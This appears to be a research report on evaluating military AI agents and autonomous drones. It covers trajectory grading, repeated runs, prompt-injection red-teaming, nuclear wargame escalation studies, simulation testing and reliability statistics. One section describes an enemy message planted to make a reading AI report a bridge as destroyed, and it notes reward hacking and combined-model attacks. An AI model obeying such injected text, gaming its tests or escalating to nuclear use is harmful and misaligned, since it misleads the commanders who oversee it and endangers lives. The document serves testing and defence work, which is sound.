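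Composability fails in an example of campaign planning in which one agent divides the work among three others. These agents produce a workable supply plan, a sound strike option and a sensible plan for gathering intelligence. But the three plans may assume different positions and timings for the same forces, a fault that appears only when somebody combines them. Human staffs might have noticed the conflict while coordinating with one another, but the agents have taken over that coordination.

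Supervision is hard to measure because approval rates are ambiguous. If officers approve 99% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent or the officers may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Testers could also insert proposals they know are bad and count how many the officers approve.

### Grading the trajectory

An outcome test of the brigade agent checks its final proposal, and a trajectory test also grades the steps that led to it. If the agent has to replace a damaged engineer company, testers might require it to check another company's current task before proposing to move that company, to use readiness data less than six hours old, and to send nothing to the units before an officer approves. A program can check the agent's log for violations of these rules, however the agent words its proposal.

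An agent that picks the right company from a week-old report passes the outcome test but fails the trajectory test. Its choice was right by luck, and the next old report may be wrong. Trajectory grading also helps expose the reward hacking described earlier. But testers should not require one exact sequence of steps, since there may be several good ways to find a replacement.

Some requirements, such as following the commander's intent, are hard to turn into rules. Testers can ask another language model to judge the log against written criteria, which is inexpensive but unreliable. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording the criteria altered the verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to find runs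 for review, not to certify a system. A sensible check is to have experienced officers grade a sample of the same logs and see how often the judge agrees with them.

### Repeating the run

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. These differences build up in an agent because each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

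Take a task with 20 steps, at each of which the brigade agent succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps were independent and every one had to succeed, the chance of completing the task would be

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

An agent that looks almost perfect step by step would fail a third of its tasks. But the steps are not independent. An agent that misreads a map reference at step 2 may use it in every later calculation. The same 98% per step is therefore compatible with very different results:

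- If no run ever contained more than one error, 20 × 2% = 40% of runs would contain one, and 60% would succeed.
- If the errors always came together, 2% of runs would go wrong at every step and the other 98% would succeed.

An agent might notice and correct its own mistake, so a run with an error can still succeed. Testers therefore cannot calculate the success rate of the whole task from those of its steps. They have to run the whole task many times and record how often it succeeds, where each failed run first went wrong, how often the agent recovered, and how much the final proposals differ between runs.

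Tests of AI agents also need repeated runs of each task, because two quite different agents can have the same overall success rate of 67%. One might have a 67% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on two-thirds of tasks and always fails on the rest. With five runs per task, the first agent would succeed all five times on only about 13% of tasks, and the second on 67%. A staff could learn which tasks not to give the second agent, but could not be sure that the first would succeed on any given task.

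For a fair comparison, testers keep the model version, settings, tools and starting memory the same in every run. If the agent remembers earlier work, they should also repeat the tests with the memory it has accumulated over, say, a week of operations. Before comparing designs, they should measure how much results vary between runs of the same design. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating several agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. A programme that ran each of these designs only once could easily choose one that scored best by chance.

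### Prompt injection and red-teaming

A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish orders from information. Prompt injection exploits this. An enemy who expects the brigade agent to read intercepted messages could send one with an instruction for any AI reading it to list a certain bridge as destroyed. If the agent follows this instruction, it will leave the bridge out of its plans. A format check would not catch the message, because it is ordinary text in the right format.

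Testers can measure the danger by running a set of tasks twice, once with normal documents and once with a hostile instruction hidden in one of them. They vary the wording and position of the instruction and count how often the agent follows it. As a control, they can put a harmless sentence in the same place, because any extra text might change the agent's answer. If the agent has a lasting memory, testers should continue testing after removing the document, since the false report about the bridge may remain in the agent's notes.

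A red team changes its attacks as it learns how the system responds. It should attack the complete system as well as each agent. In a 2024 experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe on their own, although the experiment did not involve a command system and the attacker chose how to combine the models.

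Dividing the work among specialists can leave similar gaps. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes a security team that looks for familiar software flaws but never tries deceptive inputs, and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts but never considers an attack. The system passes both reviews and remains vulnerable. With the brigade agent, a cyber team might prove that nobody can break into the network, but the false report about the bridge would arrive through a normal channel.

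Monitoring may catch some attacks. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), during recent testing of NGC2, the US Army's new command platform, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour by one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may be harder to detect, because it can do damage using only the tools and data it is allowed to use.

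The Pentagon's best-known public red-teaming exercise for language models concerned medicine. In January 2025, its AI office announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Developers can use these findings to fix the models, but the count is not a failure rate, because participants were searching for problems. The findings are also of little use for predicting how the models would perform in headquarters work, where an enemy would write some of the documents.

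### Escalation in wargames

Many headquarters decisions have no correct answer to grade against, so researchers instead measure a model's tendencies, especially its tendency to escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five were prone to sudden escalation. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. All these models are now obsolete, but newer experiments use similar designs.

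In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

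Each of these percentages is based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times a rule that simulated accidents had replaced its choice (a final nuclear warning in one game, an expanded nuclear campaign in the other) with a more extreme one. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

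*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which used real countries. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, collecting about 380,000 answers.

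In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in under 2% of its answers. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see.

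Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unknown whether experts would have been more consistent. The models also had to choose from a short list of answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

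Critics reply that such results depend on the prompts. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the 2024 wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

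The wording of a request can greatly affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%.

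These rates do not predict what the model would advise in a real crisis, because the prompt presented the decision as a board game, described the model's leaders as expecting to win, and left out any mention of casualties. Wording also did not affect every model, since five of the nine recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

The critics are right that a model's rate of escalation depends on the prompt. This does not make the models safe to use, because officers will word their requests in many ways, often under a deadline. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. In the larger experiment, the choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes, which raised a model's rate of nuclear recommendations by at most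 8.3 percentage points. The average rate was 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

A headquarters has to test the system as its staff will use it, with the same standing instructions, documents and temperature setting. Testers should then vary the officers' wording and see which recommendations change.

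### Trials with staff officers

A model that gives good advice when tested alone may still make a staff perform worse, for example by persuading officers to drop a correct plan. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* recommends testing models as an army would test junior staff officers, on whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. It also calls for uplift studies, which compare performance on the same task with and without AI. It found that only about 2% of benchmark studies of language models concern defence. The researchers behind that figure also worked on the nuclear benchmark and are proposing their own defence benchmarks, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the shortage looks real.

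For the brigade agent, testers could give 20 staff teams two planning problems of similar difficulty, with a false report planted in each. Each team would solve one problem with the agent and one without it. Half the teams would use it on the first problem and half on the second. Testers would record how long each plan took and whether the team caught the false report, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which ones involved the agent. This comparison could reveal tradeoffs that a test of the agent alone could not. For example, if the agent saved two hours but teams using it missed the false report twice as often, the commander would have to decide whether the time saved was worth the risk.

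The Pentagon has publicly described a much simpler test. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (The Star, 2026) reports that, from March 2026, the department tested which rival language models 25 of its "power users" preferred. Preferences matter because people avoid tools they dislike, but a model can be popular because it writes fluently and answers fast. Heavy users of AI may also be more forgiving, or better at spotting errors, than ordinary staff officers.

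More thorough trials may follow. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that runs the same tests on any supplier's AI and scores the results. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the request covers automated red-teaming and tests on degraded networks. The request also includes a way to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which is the comparison a staff trial needs.

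The programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, also seeks benchmarks for work at every classification level, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). Bidders had about two weeks to explain how they would set scoring criteria and baselines and prevent gaming. The software for running tests is probably easier to build than the scoring criteria, because deciding what counts as a good plan requires experienced officers, who may disagree. A standard set of tests also gives suppliers a fixed target to train towards, and a model may learn to recognise the tests.

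### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "this agent gives commanders sound advice". The weak point is the argument linking test results to behaviour in service, because it relies on all eight assumptions. They propose ten narrower claims. The examples here apply the first six to the brigade agent and the last four to a version that divides its work among several agents.

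| Claim | What testers would have to show |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is fit for one stated job, such as proposing moves within the brigade |
| Correct trajectories | They can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Enforceable limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against set rules and blocks violations |
| Discrimination | They can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
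| Diagnosis | They can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | When officers withdraw a false report, it also disappears from the agent's notes and plans in time |
| Composition | They can measure and explain how the whole system differs from its tested parts |
| Interfaces | They can observe and test the messages between agents |
| Attribution and propagation | They can find where an error began and how it spread |
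| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only when agents work together |

Enforceable limits are the most practical of these for a headquarters. A simple program can stop the brigade agent from issuing an order that no officer has approved, whatever the language model writes. But nobody can write a similar rule for "propose a sensible move", so this claim covers only the part of the agent's behaviour that people can specify precisely. For several other claims, the methods are recent proposals that nobody has validated in a command setting, and some of the evidence can come only from monitoring the system after fielding.

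Richard and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their review. They read only public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. They ran no experiments and mostly inferred from the properties of agents that the old methods would fail. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. Supervision is one of the eight assumptions, but none of the ten claims covers it, because testing it requires experiments with human operators, which were outside the review's scope. The Pentagon's assurance that commanders will stay in charge of Agent Network depends on evidence from such experiments.

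## Testing in simulation

Testers run autonomous vehicles mostly in simulation, where software calculates how the vehicle, its sensors, the weather and the enemy behave. A headquarters agent that only reads and writes can repeat a task hundreds of times overnight, but an armed drone needs a crew and a test range for every flight, and some of the most informative flights would end in a crash. For fighter aircraft, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) gives the further reason that real flight data are scarce, costly and often classified.

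Simulation is also fast. Ten thousand flights of ten minutes each would take one drone about 1,670 hours. Fifty computers, each running at 20 times real speed, could simulate them in 100 minutes. However, the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems warns that decision software built to run in real time may lose realism when testers speed up the simulation.

### From pure software to mixed exercises

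| Type | What is real | What is simulated | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | The drone's software | Everything else | The drone turns towards a hillside to keep a tank in view |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the drone's own computer | Camera and navigation signals, and the drone's motion | Labels reach the flight controls half a second late |
| Live, virtual and constructive | A drone in flight | Some of the other forces | The drone loses track when several vehicles scatter |

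The last type, live-virtual-constructive simulation, is named for three kinds of force. Live forces are real people using real equipment, virtual forces are real people using simulated equipment, and constructive forces are simulated people using simulated equipment. For example, testers could fly a real drone over an empty range and feed constructive tanks into its software.

Mixing the three makes dangerous tests safer, but each test covers only the parts that are real. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes an uncrewed US jet that fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly, but not that it would destroy a real aircraft.

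### Running and scoring the scenarios

Testers start from the operational design domain. For the drone, they list factors such as height, wind, terrain, the number of vehicles and the strength of any jamming, and software draws a value for each factor in each run. If values are drawn as often as testers expect them to occur in service, the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate in service. Spreading the values evenly covers unusual conditions better, but the share of failed runs then no longer estimates that rate.

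The simulator then runs each scenario, and a program scores the result. Useful scores include how long the drone kept the tank in view and how close it came to the ground. A distance is more informative than a pass or fail, because if the drone cleared a ridge by only two metres, testers know to try similar scenarios next.

*AutonomyLens* (2026), a proposed design for automating this loop, gives the example of a rescue drone that loses track of a missing person near dense trees as the wind picks up and satellite navigation weakens. The software would record the drone's data and the changing conditions, then generate follow-up runs with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of navigation. The proposal also warns that a language model asked to explain the failure may give too simple an account when there were several causes.

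Software can also write some of the tests. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), an automated tester received 50 suspected flaws in open-source drone autopilots and produced a valid simulator test for 36 on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. A test counted as valid if it ran and matched the suspected flaw, so these figures do not measure how many of the flaws were real.

Finally, testers replay some cases on the drone's own computer, and a few in flight. They should include runs that the drone passed, because replaying only the failures could show that the simulator is too harsh but not that it is too lenient, which is the more dangerous error.

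### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing has a second program choose the disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, and learn which ones make the system fail. It looks for the most probable route to failure, because almost any vehicle will crash if the disturbances are bad enough. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

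maximise *P*(path), subject to the path ending in a failure.

A path is everything that happens in one run, step by step. If the disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, … are independent and nothing else is random, then

*P*(path) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ).

Suppose the drone can hit a hillside in two ways. One takes a single extreme gust with a probability of one in a million. The other takes three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in 20, or one in 8,000 together. If the other steps are equally likely in both cases, the second way is 125 times as likely as the first, and engineers should fix it first. A tester who tried only single gusts of increasing strength would miss it.

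The search usually relies on reinforcement learning. The program receives a reward for each likely disturbance it chooses and a penalty if the run ends without a crash. The penalty is larger the further the drone stayed from the ground. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, so the program can receive its reward one step at a time.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. They searched for the most likely near-collisions between two and three aircraft and reported them to the developers. The search required no knowledge of the system's internal workings, and one version required only control of the simulator's random numbers. This suits military testers, who may not have the contractor's source code.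 They still need a copy of the software that runs in a simulator, and the Department of Defense's guidebook advises them to negotiate for it in the contract.

Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. The drone's testers could compare a retrained model with its predecessor in the same way to find failures that the retraining introduced.

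Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find failures that no system could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly, which wastes testers' time. They reduced both problems by building knowledge of the task into the reward. For the drone, testers might ignore crashes in a downdraught too strong for any aircraft of its size, and give extra reward for a crash unlike the earlier ones.

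The most likely failure is harder for armed forces to identify, because an enemy may cause it. Testers can estimate the probability of a gust from weather records, but they have no records for estimating the probability that an enemy will jam a drone just as it turns towards a ridge, and a competent enemy will pick that moment. They can instead set assumed limits on what the enemy can do and search for the worst result within them. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes a similar search for false sensor data that would pass a drone's integrity checks and still ruin its mission.

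As with adversarial attacks and red-teaming, a search that finds no failures does not prove that the drone is safe, and the number of failures found is not the drone's failure rate.

### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Importance sampling does estimate a rate. Testers deliberately run dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each run less weight to compensate. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in service, *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the testers drew it, and *N* is the number of runs, then

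estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) over all failed runs.

Suppose severe gusts occur on one flight in 1,000, and the drone crashes on 20% of those flights and on no others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, testers would have an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

The testers now put severe gusts in half of the 1,000 runs. About 100 of the 500 gusty runs end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. The testers can also reuse the runs if their forecast changes. If they learn that severe gusts affect one flight in 100, the weight becomes 0.02 and the estimate rises to 0.002.

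The method works well only if testers already know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose a software fault also made the drone crash on one calm flight in 1,000. Calm flights would then cause five times as many crashes as gusts do. With only 500 calm runs, the testers would have about a 60% chance of seeing no calm crash. In that case they would report one crash in 5,000 flights, when the true rate was about one in 830. A sensible programme first uses adaptive stress testing to find out which conditions to oversample, and still keeps a large share of ordinary runs.

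Running more simulations reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the simulator. Even a million runs would only give a more precise estimate of the simulated drone's failure rate, which could differ from the real drone's.

### Checking the simulator against flights

Testers validate a simulator by comparing it with live data. The Pentagon's rules for validation are in DoD Instruction 5000.61, which also covers accreditation, an official decision that a simulator is good enough for a stated use. A simulator that is good enough for planning routes may be useless for testing how a drone recovers from a steep dive.

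For the drone, a pilot could fly set manoeuvres while instruments record the controls, the wind and the flight path. Engineers would feed the same controls and wind into the simulator and measure how far the two paths diverge. They would compare simulated camera pictures with real ones separately, because the flight paths can match even if the camera model is poor. Finally, they would simulate a whole mission many times and check whether the live results fall within the range of simulated results. A match is weak evidence if that range is wide, because almost any live result would fit.

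Engineers normally use early flights to correct the simulator, so they need data from later flights to test it fairly. After one series of flights with an AI-controlled F-16, Lockheed Martin's engineers adjusted their simulation to reproduce what the aircraft had done and tested software updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026). This is an efficient way to improve an agent, but the adjusted simulation will match those flights whether or not it can predict new ones.

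Testing components separately also helps explain a failure. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor whose first flights against a real moving target went badly. The researchers could not tell whether the learned controller or the camera system had caused the problem, so they replaced the camera's input to the controller with the position of a virtual target. In six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one, the interceptor flew much as it had in simulation, which suggested that the camera system was the cause.

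The flights still exposed gaps in the simulation. The simulator had updated the controller 40 to 50 times a second, while the data link in earlier flights had done so only 10 to 20 times. Each simulated run had also ended at interception, so training had never covered what happens afterwards. In the air, the interceptor flew straight through the virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again.

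A simulator that matches test flights may still be wrong in conditions that testers have not flown. A wing's lift rises almost in proportion to its angle to the airflow until, often at about 15 degrees, the wing stalls and lift falls. A simulator that assumed lift kept rising could match every flight below 12 degrees and be dangerously wrong at 20. More flights below 12 degrees would make testers more confident in the simulator without making it more accurate at 20.

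Engineers know about stalls and model them, but they are less likely to know how a new jammer affects a drone's navigation or how a tank crew reacts to being watched. The guidebook uses the term "reality gap" for uncertainties and interactions that a simulator leaves out. Testers can partly check for this gap by running the same scenario in simulators built by different teams. If the results disagree, at least one simulator is wrong and testers should test the scenario in a real flight, though simulators that agree may share a wrong assumption. Learned controllers make the gap worse because they may exploit a flaw in the simulator or fly in ways that no pilot would, in conditions where nobody thought to collect data.

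### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The best-documented attempt to cross this gap is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also ran the 2020 contest described earlier. According to Defense News (2024), the agents that beat human pilots in simulation still had to learn safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, before they could fly a real one.

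For the flights, DARPA used the US Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Teams first tested their agents in software, then with hardware in the loop. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives one developer's pass marks. An agent had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the offensive and be killed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. In the air, the rules for breaking off a fight included a minimum height of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft.

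AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. All their opponents were simulated. DARPA's agents, from four developers, fought at close range, while agents from a separate Air Force programme fought beyond visual range. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the Air Force team revised its agents with flight data and flew them again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It does not give the size of these differences.

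In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a human-piloted F-16. It started with defensive manoeuvres, to build confidence in its safety, then moved to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time. They never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

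Over 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That averages nearly 5,000 lines a flight, so the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Some changes came from pilots, who told Shield AI that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot and suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

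The flights are good evidence that a careful team can test changing AI software in a fighter without an accident, but they reveal little about how well the agents fight, because DARPA and the Air Force declined to say how often the X-62A won. The agents also kept an advantage that the 2020 winner had in simulation. The test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents received the opponent's position and movement directly as data and did not have to find the opponent with a sensor.

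### What followed by 2026

In 2025, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin tried to bridge the gap between simulation and real flight in a project called Have Remy. They trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simple simulations with randomly varied physics, hoping that the real aircraft's behavior would fall within the range of variation. The best agents advanced to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A against simulated missiles in about six flights, according to Aerospace America.

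The agents mostly flew as expected. But to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Three participants told the magazine that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation to flight. The project focused on that transfer rather than on whether the agents evaded every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. But the magazine reports no numerical measure of how closely flight matched simulation.

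In April 2026, the X-62A's agents began working from a real sensor, an infrared pod. They used it to make 27 intercepts of a live T-38 trainer over eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The number of failed attempts is not public, so the success rate is unknown. At the same time, the school tested stricter software limits on what an autonomous agent may do, a kind of run-time assurance. It plans to add a radar next.

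The work has also spread beyond a single aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot take back control with a switch and leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A follow-on programme will use several of these aircraft to test groups of agents beyond visual range. Simulating those fights will be harder because they depend on what each side's sensors detect through jamming and clutter. Search calls a rigid attempt to replicate sensor performance "a losing strategy" because the sensors and their software change too quickly.

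## How much reliability a number of test runs can demonstrate

Real flights are scarce, so testers need to know how much they can conclude from a few. The X-62A, for example, made only 21 in its first ten months with AI agents aboard. Testers can treat each flight as a run that either succeeds or fails. For the drone, a run could be one search of an area with vehicles in it. The drone succeeds if it reports every tank, labels no civilian vehicle as a tank and returns without crashing.

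### The zero-failure formula

Call the required reliability *R*. If a drone's reliability is exactly *R* and its runs are independent (the result of one does not change the chances of another), it will complete *n* runs without a failure with probability *R*ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a drone no better than this would rarely pass. If they want confidence *C*, it may pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

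*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so dividing by ln(*R*) reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*).

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) is 298.1, so the test needs 299 runs. The last column of the table assumes that one drone makes two flights a day.

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Runs without a failure | Time for the drone |
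|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | 11 days |
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 1 month |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4 years |

The number of failure-free runs needed to demonstrate a permitted failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate. At the same confidence, 21 faultless flights of an unchanged aircraft would show a reliability of only 87%.

The 95% means that a drone with a reliability of 99% or less would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the drone is reliable enough.

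Allowing a single failure makes the test much longer. The chance of at most one failure in *n* runs is *R*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *R*)*R*ⁿ⁻¹. For 99% reliability, this falls to 5% at 473 runs, compared with 299 if testers allow no failures and 628 if they allow two. Testers must decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan 299 runs but extend the test to 473 after one failure, a drone with 99% reliability has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

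Zero-failure tests also often reject good drones. A drone that fails once in 200 runs, half the permitted rate, would pass the 299-run test only 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends a power analysis for such cases, which also sets the chance that a good system passes. To give this drone about an 80% chance of passing, testers would need roughly 2,000 runs and could allow up to 12 failures.

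The same arithmetic applies to labelled pictures. The model that found 19 of 20 tanks had a recall of 95%, but with so few tanks, testers could only be 95% confident that its true recall was above 78%. To show with the same confidence that it labels fewer than one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a tank, they need 2,995 civilian vehicles and no false labels. A few days of video may contain that many, but they must be different vehicles, because 2,995 frames of one parked lorry count for little more than one run.

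### How military AI breaks the formula's conditions

The formula holds only if the runs are independent and represent the conditions of use, the system does not change during testing, and testers recognise every failure.

**Conditions of use.** A drone's overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents, calculates a system's failure rate as

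*p*₁*θ*₁ + *p*₂*θ*₂ + …,

where *p*₁ is the share of tasks of one type, *θ*₁ is the failure rate on those tasks, and so on. Suppose the drone fails on 0.5% of searches in open country and 10% in woodland. If 5% of searches are in woodland, it fails on just under 1% overall. An enemy who discovers this weakness will move tanks under the trees. If 80% of searches are then in woodland, the same drone fails on 8.1%.

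Test data should therefore reflect how likely each condition is. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), which advised the Pentagon on evaluating AI models, acknowledges that information about these likelihoods is limited in contested settings, and suggests adjusting the test set when the threat changes. Testers who keep separate scores for each condition can also recalculate the drone's failure rate when the enemy moves into the woods, but not when the enemy invents a disguise that no test included.

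**Independence.** Failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes after road conditions suddenly change. Suppose testers fly the drone ten times a day for 30 days, keeping to one valley each day. If each day's flights either all succeed or all fail, the testers have 30 independent results instead of 300. With no failures, 30 results support a reliability of 90%, while 300 would support 99%. Repeating one planning problem 59 times with a headquarters agent likewise shows only how reliable the agent is on that problem.

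Salako and Zhao also found that a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because an unbroken series of successes may mean only that the runs were very similar, while a few isolated failures suggest that failures do not cluster.

Copies of one model are especially likely to fail together. Suppose three drones search the same field and report a tank when at least two of them see it. Each drone misses 5% of tanks. If their errors were independent, the group would miss

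3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

But if all three carry the same model and see the tank from similar angles, they may miss the same tanks, and the group's miss rate could be close to 5%. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence assumption on AI agents and found that it overstates the benefit of redundancy when the agents share a model.

Using several different models helps, but less than it would if they failed independently. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program. When the versions were tested on a million inputs, several failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, three models from three suppliers are all likely to fail to recognize a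 tank under a net in poor light.

Strictly, a count of successful runs applies only to an unchanged system, so each retraining of the drone's model resets the count to zero. If developers update the model every month and testers can fly 60 times a month, no version will have enough flights to show much more than 95% reliability. Testers usually assume that a small update keeps most of the old evidence valid, which is often reasonable. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to be sure of a fix seems to be running the software for a long time afterwards.

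A fixed safety monitor can make it more plausible to assume that the failure rate stays constant across updates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a simple monitor without machine learning might keep a driverless car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. They call this a first approximation because an update also changes which failures the monitor has to catch.

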